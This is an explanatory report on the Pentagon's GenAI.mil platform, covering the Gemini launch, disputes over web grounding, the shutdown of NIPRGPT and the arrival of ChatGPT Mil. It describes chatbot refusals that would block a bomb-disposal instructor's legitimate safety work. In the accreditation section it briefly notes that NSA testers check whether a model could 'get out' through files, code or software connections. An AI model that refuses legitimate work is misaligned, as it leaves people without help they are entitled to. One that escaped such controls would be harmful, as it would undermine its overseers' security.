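# ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform

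## What GenAI.mil is and where it came from

GenAI.mil is the website through which the US Defense Department gives its staff access to commercial AI models. On February 9, 2026, the department announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT would join Google's Gemini on the site. By then, 1.1 million people had used GenAI.mil, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*. ChatGPT did not become available there until August 31, when the department released it along with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

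The Department of War's February press release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, promised ChatGPT to all 3 million personnel but gave no start date. "Department of War" is a secondary title that President Trump gave the Defense Department by executive order in September 2025. Changing the legal name would take an act of Congress.

### Who runs the site and who can use it

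The Department of War opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Gemini as the only model. Its launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), credits the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in the research and engineering office. Emil Michael heads that office as under secretary and is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. But the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which contracts for and runs much of the Pentagon's AI, lists the launch in its timeline as its own work. Both accounts can be true because the CDAO has been part of Michael's organization since August 14, 2025.

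Until that move, the head of the CDAO had answered directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-highest official. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the change as "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the CDAO's predecessor, thought it signaled to the force that AI was no longer a priority. Defenders of the move expected faster results from putting research and fielding under one official. They seem to have been right about GenAI.mil, since the site opened less than four months after the move and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce to start using it immediately.

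The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the new wording marks no technical milestone and leaves existing AI regulations unchanged. Vincent also found that the office's redesigned website names only two officials, its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions listed more, so it is now harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible for a given program.

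Service members, civilian employees and contractors may use GenAI.mil. By early February 2026, five of the six military branches had made it their main platform for generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton. Its members could reportedly still open GenAI.mil from their government devices.

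Staff first learned of the site from a pop-up on their work computers that included the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior official in one Army office told DefenseScoop that people there wondered whether they had been hacked (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*). The site offered Gemini, and a side panel listed Grok, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as coming soon. Since the end of August, users have been able to choose between Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT before typing a request in ordinary language. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by Lopez for the Pentagon's own news service, presents this choice as a way to get "a first, second and third opinion". A GenAI.mil Task Force led by two captains has also placed technical experts with some units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, to help in person (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating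 Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

### Language models and document lookup

Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all run on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software adjusts it to improve its predictions. It then answers questions the same way, one fragment at a time. This basic process does not check the answer against a record of facts, so a model can write a fluent paragraph about an Army regulation that does not exist. The Pentagon usually speaks of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones available at a given time, and these make such mistakes too.

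Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a common remedy for a model's reliance on its training data. Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the request. The model then uses those passages to write its answer, and it can cite them so the reader can check it. If a clerk asks how long an office must keep its travel receipts, a model relying only on its training might give an old rule or a civilian one, but retrieval lets it work from the current regulation.

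In June 2026 the CDAO (2026) moved GAMECHANGER, a search and analysis tool with more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. A model that draws on documents will repeat any errors in them, and it can misread them even when they are accurate. Users of the military's earlier AI tools often assembled their own sets of documents, and one defense official told DefenseScoop that this worked well because people could choose accurate texts for the job at hand.

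### What data the site may hold

Much of the department's paperwork is neither public nor secret, including controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires its holders to protect. Staff may not paste CUI into the ordinary commercial ChatGPT. Breaking Defense reported that Pentagon security officials were worried early on by AI companies' tendency to store what users type and add it to their training data. A defense official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) called it "obvious" that CUI cannot go into a commercial model and said the department therefore has to build a separate environment for it.

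How secure that environment must be depends on its impact level. The Pentagon uses these levels to match cloud services with the sensitivity of the data they may hold. There are four in use (levels 1 and 3 no longer exist):

| Impact level | Data it covers | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other data of low sensitivity | A public notice of a base open day |
| 4 | CUI | A unit's personnel roster |
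| 5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | The same roster, if its owner requires the stronger protection |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | A secret operations plan |

GenAI.mil operates at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the highest level for sensitive unclassified data, so it is not approved for secret or top secret data. Breaking Defense describes that approval as much harder to get.

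Level 5 sets an upper limit on the data the system can hold, but the rules for users can be stricter. In the site's first weeks, the department prohibited staff from uploading personal data, according to people who spoke to DefenseScoop. That ban appears to have covered personnel rosters, which a Level 5 system can hold.

To reach Level 5, a model needs accreditation, the formal security approval for handling a given kind of government data. A former defense official who took part in such tests told Nextgov that the process was "arduous" and that two agencies share it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, which includes finding the computing power and tracking users and their security conditions. The National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. An accredited model can still give wrong answers, because the process covers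 only the security of the system and its data.

### The military's earlier chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, and some experts soon called for a pause in developing such systems. Pentagon leaders urged their workforce not to support a pause, arguing that it could let America's adversaries get ahead. In August 2023 they set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to identify safe uses of generative AI in the department and the risks involved. The task force issued early department-wide guidance. In late 2024 the CDAO announced plans to wind down the task force.

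Meanwhile, the services were acquiring their own chatbots. The Air Force Research Laboratory built NIPRGPT, a general-purpose assistant named after NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. The Army had a similar assistant called CamoGPT. Ask Sage is a commercial product that gives government customers access to several companies' models through one interface. DefenseScoop describes the three as a group as trained and authorized on sensitive, unclassified and some classified military data. NIPRGPT was for unclassified work, and the other two handled the classified data.

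Each service had its own rules, and disagreements over who owned the data and how to buy the tools kept the effort fragmented. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* reports that Michael said at the launch of GenAI.mil that the department had "very little to show" for the past five years of AI. That was harsh, since people were using the earlier tools every day, but he had a point about their limited reach, because some of the troops who tried GenAI.mil in its first week had never used any of the earlier military models.

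People who knew the older tools were less impressed with the new site. One defense official told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that colleagues were "furious" because it could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was about to retire. A defense official quoted in the same article saw it as a collection of separate commercial products that would lock the department in. These comments were anonymous and came from the first nine days, when Gemini was the only model available. The complaint about lock-in is weaker since two competitors arrived in August, because users can now switch companies easily, though it is less clear that they can move saved work, such as a customized assistant, from one company's product to another's. The Army chose to keep its existing models available alongside GenAI.mil.

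### The contracts and the policy behind them

The commercial models came to the Pentagon through four contracts that the CDAO awarded in the summer of 2025. OpenAI got the first in June, and xAI, Google and Anthropic got similar ones some weeks later. Each was worth up to $200 million and paid for "frontier AI projects", which included language models, cloud infrastructure and agents (AI models set up to carry out multi-step tasks, often with access to files or tools). According to DefenseScoop, officials presented the deals as a way to bring the best commercial AI to most of the workforce, though GenAI.mil was still months away. Three of the four companies now have models on the site. The fourth, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon over whether the military could use Claude for anything the law allows.

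The platform is based on two policy documents. The White House published the first, the AI Action Plan, on July 23, 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the plan's defense section calls for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI while keeping its use secure and reliable, and proposes a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems. According to MeriTalk's summary, the adoption is meant to range from warfighting to back-office work. Three weeks after the plan's release, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under Michael and cited the plan as his reason.

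The second document is the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, a six-page memo from Hegseth dated January 9, 2026. It divides the department's AI work into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Most are closer to combat than an office chatbot is. One develops ways of fighting with and against AI, and another builds agents for battle management. GenAI.mil is also on the list, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* noted that it was the only one of the seven the public already knew about. Hegseth wants its models available eventually "at all classification levels", which would take the site well beyond Level 5.

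He also set a deadline for giving military users the newest commercial models. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, lists it as an "AI Model Parity" requirement that these models reach users within 30 days of their public release. A month after the memo was signed, the department announced the ChatGPT partnership as "a direct execution" of the strategy. Staff could first use the model 203 days after that announcement. This delay is not a strict test of the deadline, which runs from a model's public release rather than from a press announcement.

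## Google's Gemini, the first model on the platform

Google's Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil from December 9, 2025, until the end of August 2026. The Pentagon gave it to everyone first and left much of the explanation for later. Emil Michael had described this approach to reporters a few days before the launch, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*. He compared AI to the first touchscreen phones, which confused people used to a keyboard, and said staff needed to have the tool in front of them to start learning it.

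### The launch and Hegseth's order

Michael announced the site at a conference on December 9 and promised that three million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week. Several officials had known for months that it was coming but told DefenseScoop they had not expected a launch like this one. A pop-up appeared on staff computers with a stylized logo, a slogan about victory and "real innovation", and a link. Some Army staff suspected a hack. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), published by the department's own news service, reported that others at the Pentagon thought it might be a cybersecurity test. By the next morning, posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had confirmed that the site was real.

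Hegseth gave the order in a memo to all personnel. Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, reported that staff should log in, learn the platform and make it part of their daily work immediately. Hegseth wrote that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day", using the military's term for a unit's regular cycle of briefings, meetings and reports. The memo didn't set a minimum amount of use, name any task that required AI or specify a penalty for ignoring it.

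People disagreed about how binding the department-wide mandate was. One senior Army official told DefenseScoop that the mandate made this launch feel different from earlier ones. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit complained that the site had been "shoved into our face", but said he didn't feel forced to use it. He had decided to wait until someone told him which workflows it was for.

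In a video that day, Hegseth called AI the future of American warfare and said the new tool would help the military analyze video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). The first uses that troops described to reporters were more modest, mostly paperwork such as emails, awards packages and performance reviews.

### Training and rules at the start

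In its launch release, the Department of War said it was providing free training to all employees. A little over a week later, people inside the department told DefenseScoop that it had not yet released formal training or a comprehensive guide. The Air Force leader said he had received no training.

Both accounts can be accurate. An online training page existed by the day after the launch, since Lopez gave its address. But people had to find the page themselves and could easily miss it, and anyone expecting an instructor could truthfully report that there was no training. Several users pointed out that the military trains people on nearly all its other equipment. Demand for training still exceeded supply six months later. Michael said in June that 50,000 people, about one in thirty users by his own count, had signed up and that there was a waitlist, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people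 use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

When GenAI.mil launched, the department already had interim guidance on generative AI, issued in October 2023, and the Navy had issued its own a month before that. A green banner on the site reminded users what they could share, and a notice told them to double-check the answers. A reservist told DefenseScoop that users had to find any further explanation themselves.

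In June, Michael said of the period before the launch that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that". He said the department had since written clear policies, which he compared to the rules for a web browser. The comparison works for forbidden material, because staff already know there are things they shouldn't search for at work. It is less helpful for deciding how far to trust an answer, which most of the people DefenseScoop interviewed were struggling to do.

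Six weeks after the launch, the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) gave its members more specific instructions. They could enter CUI, but not classified material, health records or other personal data. They had to verify any output before using it officially, and they were accountable for whatever they produced with it.

The rule on personal data has since changed. *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, Semper Admin Portal's online guide for Marines, says that by late November 2026 the site could accept 36 categories of personal data, including Social Security numbers. The list includes "medical information", but "protected health information" is still forbidden. The guide tells Marines to keep medical records out and not to submit anything they are unsure about.

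### What Gemini for Government offered

Gemini for Government is the version of Google's AI that the company sells to public agencies. To open it on GenAI.mil, staff needed a military identity card and a computer on the department's unclassified network. The Marine Corps listed what they found there in January:

- a chat window, with saved conversations that users could organize and return to
- file upload, for PDF, Word and plain text documents
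- RAG, using documents that the user supplied
- "deep research", a mode for longer investigations
- "secure web grounding", which let the model draw on web pages.

Google Cloud (2025) suggested using Gemini to summarize policy handbooks, draw up compliance checklists and pick out the key terms in a contract's statement of work. The company also said it never uses the department's data on the platform to train its public models. This answered one of the troops' questions, but they also wanted to know who could see their requests.

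When Lopez asked the site how it would help the department, its answer included analyzing satellite images and checking computer code for security problems. A language model's description of its own abilities is weak evidence of what it can do in a particular setting. The Marine Corps' list did not include image analysis.

### The dispute over web search

Web grounding is a form of RAG that uses web pages as its documents. Software turns the user's question into search queries and looks for matching pages in an index, a stored copy of web content. Markers in the answer link statements to their source pages.

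The Department of War said at the launch that grounding answers against Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", or false statements that a model presents as fact. But a defense official who knew the military's earlier language models told DefenseScoop that Gemini drew on what appeared to be cached web pages unless the user turned the feature off. The official said Google had probably selected the more authoritative sites, but that the result was "still catastrophic for accuracy in any context".

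Part of the disagreement is about what Gemini was searching. Google's representative sent DefenseScoop a link to a document on how the company curates the index, but did not answer specific questions. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes a service that fits the official's account. The service searches a subset of Google Search's content, automatically selected for customers in health care, finance and the public sector. Google updates fast-changing pages every six hours and the whole index every day.

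GenAI.mil probably uses this smaller index. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists it as authorized for government customers and explains how to turn off grounding with the ordinary Google Search. This evidence is indirect because the guide covers security standards that include Impact Level 4, one step below GenAI.mil's level. If GenAI.mil does use the smaller index, the department's release described a broader search than its staff had. In its guide to another Gemini product, *Configure grounding for Gemini Cloud Assist*, Google Cloud warns that the restricted index "might lead to lower quality responses" than full Google Search.

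Whether either index helps depends on the question. If a logistics officer asks which storms are heading for the Gulf Coast this week, a model that finished training months ago can only guess or respond that it lacks the information, unless it has access to the web. With that access, it can use a forecast that is a few hours old. The department's claim is right for questions like this, about recent facts that reliable sites publish.

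Suppose a sergeant asks how many days of leave soldiers can carry over into the next year. The public web has the current rule, but it also has older editions, forum posts and pages about civilian employees. If the search returns an old page, the model may repeat an outdated number. The daily update doesn't prevent this, because a fresh copy of a page written in 2019 still has the 2019 rule. The answer includes a citation that readers can check, but it may reassure those who don't open the page. The model was also trained on many of the same outdated pages, so it could have given the wrong number without searching. Web search might therefore make this answer better or worse.

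The official's case is strongest if the sergeant uploads the current regulation before asking. The correct text is then already in the request, so web passages can do little except repeat or contradict it. The case is also strong for a unit's internal procedures, which aren't on the public web. A search for them may return another unit's version, similar enough for the model to use and a busy reader to accept. The official was thinking of work like this, in which staff want the model to use only sources they can verify.

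The phrase "in any context" and the department's statement that web grounding would "ensure outputs are reliable" were both too strong. Neither side gave error rates for military questions with web grounding on and off, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

The official had another complaint, which I find harder to answer on the department's behalf.

Users could turn web search off, but the average user had little experience with AI, had received no training and wouldn't know to look for the setting. Leaving search on is reasonable for the storm question but a poor choice for the uploaded regulation, and users need to understand the difference to know when to turn it off. The CDAO didn't add GAMECHANGER, a better source for policy questions, until more than six months after the site opened.

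### First reactions

Information about the early reception comes mainly from DefenseScoop's interviews in the first days after the launch. Most interviewees spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to talk to the press, and there is no way to tell how common each view was.

Some military users liked Gemini a lot. A senior Army official said that its answers sounded more natural than those of some earlier models and called it "one of the better, if not the best" that the military had given him. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company. He drafted an outline, told the model what to include and what he was trying to achieve, and found that it covered points he hadn't considered. His superiors praised the result, but he warned that everything needed proofreading and fact-checking. He also noticed that younger soldiers were keener on the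 tool than their leaders, whom he likened to teachers who ban Wikipedia.

The reservist had more mixed results when he used Gemini to help write 60-day training plans. The plans were acceptable but lacked the military's doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop", or generic filler. He expected the site to save him time eventually.

Others asked whether troops should use the site for the worksheets that identify safety hazards before a visit to a rifle range, and who would be to blame if nobody caught a mistake and someone got hurt. The concern was realistic, since Google Cloud had suggested using Gemini to create "detailed risk assessments for operational planning". The Marine Corps' later rule makes the user responsible, which gives people a reason to check the output, but an inexperienced corporal may not know enough to spot a missing hazard.

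Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran who founded the military AI company EdgeRunner AI, said the service members he heard from were mostly uncertain about what was inside the model. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so troops can't check who wrote it or whether it is accurate on military subjects. Saltsman also sells AI systems to the Pentagon, but several service members independently raised similar doubts about trust and privacy.

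Some documents support the complaint that GenAI.mil did less than NIPRGPT. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that NIPRGPT ran on models from several companies, including Google and Anthropic. GenAI.mil opened with Gemini alone. The Air Force also conceded in a memo to its staff that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need". The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes document lookup (RAG) as part of NIPRGPT, but Gemini offered it too, so that can't have been the missing feature. The official who made the complaint didn't say which capabilities had gone. Collen Roller, who created NIPRGPT, told GovCIO Media & Research that he saw GenAI.mil as the next step and hoped it would make powerful commercial models easier to use.

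### Five services adopt the site

The Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its official platform on January 21, 2026. It had never had a service-wide AI tool before. In DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform*, the Corps' AI lead, Captain Christopher Clark, called the site "the first true enterprise solution" for Marines. The Army, Air Force and Space Force followed with social media posts the next week. On February 2, a Navy spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop that the site was the "mandated platform" for all Navy department users, leaving the Coast Guard as the only service that had not adopted it.

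These decisions varied in strength. The Navy worded its decision as an order. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said his department was "phasing out legacy AI systems", according to ExecutiveGov. The Marine Corps moved its general-purpose use to GenAI.mil but still allowed other approved tools, such as the Army's CamoGPT. Any Marine unit that wanted to build or buy a separate tool now needed permission from the general in charge of information. The announcements are better evidence of where the services intended to put their money and support than of daily work, because a service could adopt the platform officially without many of its members using it.

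### The end of NIPRGPT

The Air Force had released NIPRGPT in June 2024 as an experiment, partly to keep troops from putting sensitive data into commercial chatbots. More than 700,000 people across the department had used it. But the Army blocked it from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, and some AI companies argued that the Air Force was wasting money on something it could buy.

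The Air Force had always planned to close NIPRGPT, but not until 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that after GenAI.mil opened, the Air Force moved the date up to December 31, when the current contract ended, which gave users three weeks. They would lose their chat histories and workspaces, and their uploaded files would not move to the new site automatically. The Air Force provided no export tool, but told anyone with important material stored only in NIPRGPT to export or rebuild it and save it in official records.

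Finished memos and slides were supposed to be in those records already, so the main losses were probably unfinished work, collections of documents and the instructions people had refined. The Marine Corps offered its members help moving data, but only for high-priority cases. The closure must have helped GenAI.mil's adoption, since it left NIPRGPT's users looking for a replacement just as Hegseth was telling them to use the new site.

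### What it meant for suppliers

GenAI.mil came at an awkward time for BigBear.ai, a defense contractor that had agreed to buy Ask Sage for $250 million in cash. BigBear.ai announced the deal on November 10, 2025, and 29 days later the Pentagon opened a free site that did much the same thing as Ask Sage. Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, called the Pentagon's move "stupid, wasteful and moronic", according to Hunterbrook Media's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*. He also objected that GenAI.mil users would have to start from scratch each time they switched models.

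Both sides of that story had money at stake, since Chaillan was defending his own product and Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund had bet that BigBear.ai's shares would fall. BigBear.ai's results so far have been better than the headline suggested. Its revenue fell by only 1% in the first quarter of 2026, to $34.4 million, because income from Ask Sage offset most of a decline in its Army programs, according to Business Wire. In the second quarter, revenue was 13% higher than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *BigBear.ai (BBAI) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. These comparisons can't show whether Ask Sage grew, because BigBear.ai didn't own it a year earlier. Ask Sage did win new work from NASA, the Naval Research Laboratory and an Army intelligence command, Quartz reported.

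Ask Sage had some protection. The company said it could handle secret and top secret data, which GenAI.mil could not, and it had a five-year Army contract worth up to $49 million. A supplier offering only a general chatbot for unclassified work would have had a harder time competing with a free one on every desktop.

Google gained the most. In March 2026 it began introducing Gemini agents for the department's unclassified work and was discussing their use on classified networks, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). By late June, two months before ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, the CDAO reported.

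## OpenAI's ChatGPT, from announcement to launch

OpenAI and the Pentagon each announced the ChatGPT deal on February 9, 2026, but neither said when staff could start using the model. The Pentagon's release is mostly about the growth of GenAI.mil, while OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) is mainly about the product.

| | Department of War | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | None |
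| Purpose | "Mission execution and readiness" | Summarizing policy, drafting and reviewing contract documents, writing reports and checklists, research, planning |
| Data | A general reference to "secure" AI | Stays in the government environment and does not train OpenAI's public or commercial models |
| Accuracy | "Reliable capabilities" | "Reliable performance", with safeguards in the model and the platform |
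| Permitted uses | No mention | "All lawful uses" |

As evidence of reliability, the department said the site had been up 100% of the time since December, but uptime does not measure whether the answers are right. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* noted that officials had not addressed factual errors or data leaks. OpenAI discussed data in more detail but said no more about errors than the officials had. Its list of tasks included no advice to check a draft before sending it out.

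OpenAI's promise not to train "public or commercial models" on the data does not rule out using the data to improve a model that only the government has. There is no sign that OpenAI does this. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) omitted the qualification and reported that the data would not train OpenAI's models at all.

Two days after the announcement, Jeans and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions on users but had kept some guardrails. They did not say which restrictions were removed or kept, so outsiders can't tell what the military version will refuse to do. TechRadar was therefore wrong to take "all lawful uses", the contract term at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, to mean that the military's ChatGPT should have no technical restrictions. An OpenAI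 spokesperson told Reuters that the deal covered only unclassified use through GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced a separate agreement for classified networks later that month.

### Reports that ChatGPT had already arrived

Several news outlets reported in February that the military already had ChatGPT. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI had made a custom version available through GenAI.mil. Breaking Defense used the future tense in its headline, but its article described the site as "now deploying ChatGPT" and said Grok had been added in December. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* also described ChatGPT and Grok as already on the site.

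These reports were wrong. Gemini was the only model on the site until the other two were added at the end of August, as Lopez confirmed at the time. The 1.1 million people officials counted in February had therefore been using Gemini, as had everyone who described the site to reporters before August 31.

OpenAI's wording made the mistake easy to make. The company wrote that it "will deploy" a custom version of ChatGPT, but in the next sentence it switched to the present tense, saying that the system "runs in authorized government cloud infrastructure". According to Nextgov, work on a version that could handle CUI began only in February, so OpenAI's engineers had at most just started to build the system when the company wrote this.

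### The missed date in July

The military version was named ChatGPT Mil. On June 16, Mohammed Husain, OpenAI's strategic delivery lead for cyber, told a conference in Virginia that it would go live "extremely soon" and that he looked forward to a broader announcement in early July (Nextgov, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). On July 2, the Pentagon was still planning to add new models (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). ChatGPT Mil opened on August 31, about eight weeks later than Husain had indicated.

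Neither the department's launch release nor OpenAI's comments to reporters explained the missed date. On July 8, OpenAI addressed its Pentagon work by publishing a set of principles for national security partnerships. The company may have wanted to settle those principles before releasing the product, but that would better explain a delay of a few days than one of nearly two months.

A cause shared with xAI seems more likely. The Pentagon had announced its agreement with xAI in December, well before the one with OpenAI, yet both companies' models came out on the same day. The companies may have been waiting for the same thing, such as computing capacity or the software that lets users switch between their models. Or officials may simply have decided to release the models together.

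Other federal agencies had been using ChatGPT since at least January 2025, Nextgov reported, and the General Services Administration, which buys for them, negotiated a large discount that August. The military took longer partly because it wanted a version that could handle more sensitive data.

The delay meant that staff got an older model. The department's launch release did not name a version, but a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that the site was offering GPT-5.4 Terra and would soon move to GPT-5.6 Terra, which the source called OpenAI's latest frontier model. The source gave no date for the upgrade. Nextgov had reported in June that GPT-5.5 was available on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. If the source is right, ChatGPT Mil opened with a model at least one release behind GPT-5.5, which outside customers had been using for about twelve weeks, and missed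 the 30-day deadline in Hegseth's January memo.

### Preparing a model for the site

Preparing a model takes time. The team has to find computing power, keep track of users, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask, according to the former defense official who spoke to Nextgov.

Computing power is a problem because usage is hard to predict. A language model processes text in fragments called tokens, each of which takes some computation. A short question uses a few dozen tokens, while a 200-page contract uses more than 100,000, and a model that works through a task in several steps may have to read the contract more than once. Husain said at the June conference that the most valuable work would take more tokens, and he expected the cost of each completed task to become a bigger part of the discussion. A commercial service can handle a busy morning by using spare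 capacity elsewhere, but ChatGPT Mil is less able to do this because OpenAI has promised to keep the data inside the government environment. The department therefore needs enough capacity there for the busiest hour of the week, or users will have to wait.

The system also has to identify each user and limit what that person can see. Suppose a contracting office sets up a shared folder of bids from competing companies. A contractor employed by one of those companies may have a valid GenAI.mil account, but must not be able to ask the model to summarize a rival's bid. When a civilian in the office moves to another job, someone has to remove that person's access to the folder. Among three million people, some are always changing jobs, units or employers, so permissions need constant updating.

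Compiling data means deciding which documents the model can look up, making sure they are current and recording who may read them. Anticipating requests partly means deciding what the model should refuse. Commercial chatbots refuse to answer many questions about explosives, for good reason. A bomb-disposal instructor writing an unclassified safety handout might ask some of the same questions, and a refusal would make the tool useless for that job. This is probably one reason OpenAI agreed to remove some of its usual restrictions. But the system can't easily distinguish the instructor from a soldier planning a crime, since both have valid accounts.

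While the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) tests it for ways in or out. The model can get out only if it has some means of acting beyond its own text. It has very few in a plain chat window but more if it can open files, run code or call other software, and the NSA has to check each of these connections. If the testers find a flaw, someone has to fix it and the testers have to check again, which makes it difficult to promise a launch date.

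The Department of War announced in August that ChatGPT Mil had accreditation for CUI at Impact Level 5, but very little is public about the process. The department did not name the company whose cloud hosts the model, describe the NSA's findings or say how long each stage took. It also did not say how much of the work DISA and the NSA must repeat when OpenAI releases a new version. If they have to repeat most of it, the 30-day deadline will be almost impossible to meet.

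### ChatGPT Mil at launch

The version of ChatGPT that opened on August 31 looks much like the ordinary product. The department said it "brings a familiar commercial experience" to the site and listed chat, files, projects and custom GPTs as its main features.

Users can type a request and attach files to it. Projects keep the files and conversations for a long piece of work together, so that someone preparing an exercise over six months doesn't have to keep explaining it. A custom GPT is a version of the chatbot that a user gives standing instructions for a recurring job. Vincent's source gave filling in travel forms and responding to contracting opportunities as examples. An office could write its instructions for travel claims once and let everyone use them, although a mistake in those instructions would affect every claim.

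Vincent's source also described an "Offline Search" feature that gives detailed citations and can be refreshed as new information emerges. The name suggests that ChatGPT Mil searches a stored collection instead of the live web. If so, it might avoid some of the trouble users had with Gemini's web grounding, provided the documents are chosen carefully, but it would be less useful for anything that happened since the last refresh. The source did not say what the collection contains or how often it changes.

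The department said it would add other features "over time" but did not name them or give dates. It did not mention agents in its release, although staff had already built many of them on the site with Google's tools.

A defense official helping to announce the product told Nextgov that, of the two older models, Gemini was better for searching and for collecting material from particular sources, and ChatGPT for "more, like, text-based work". This was one person's preference. Lopez reported that the department was offering free training on each model, live and on demand.

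OpenAI mostly suggested using ChatGPT Mil for paperwork. A person familiar with the company's work told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and that much of it consists of routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that Northern Command, which defends North America, might use the model to plan disaster response with civilian agencies. These ideas predate the launch, so they don't show how anyone has used the model.

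There is little evidence from after the launch. In September, the Pentagon's top AI official said that more than 2 million people had used GenAI.mil in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department had counted about 1.7 million total users at the end of August, roughly the same as at the start of July. So the site seems to have gained at least 300,000 users within a month of the launch.

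ChatGPT may well have attracted many of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine cited a study of web traffic in January in which ChatGPT received nearly 65% of the general public's visits to chatbot sites, about three times Gemini's share. But Grok arrived on the same day, and people were coming back from summer leave. The September figure covers the whole site, so it doesn't measure how many people chose ChatGPT or whether it helped them.

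### Whether anyone may use it for combat

OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov before the launch that they did not want to use the site's models for combat. OpenAI also gave a practical reason, which was that ChatGPT needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. That argument is convincing for a patrol with a poor signal, but less so for a headquarters with fast networks, where officers do much of the planning for combat.

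The published rules for users don't support what the officials said on background. The January message from the Marine Corps has rules on data and checking but doesn't prohibit combat use. The later guide from the Semper Admin Portal warns of disciplinary action against Marines who enter health records or classified information. It has no similar warning about combat, and it mentions planning and analysis as ordinary work.

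The Pentagon's wider guidance on generative AI also leaves the question open. A CDAO spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the guidance favors risk management over outright bans. Each part of the department documents the risks of a particular use, decides which it can accept and plans how to reduce the others. Two commands could follow this process and reach different decisions, with one forbidding its staff to use ChatGPT for anything near a battlefield and the other accepting the risk.

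For its article *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, NOTUS asked the department about intelligence analysis, targeting, work on weapons and decisions to use force. An official replied that tools on GenAI.mil are certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Level 5, which did not answer the question.

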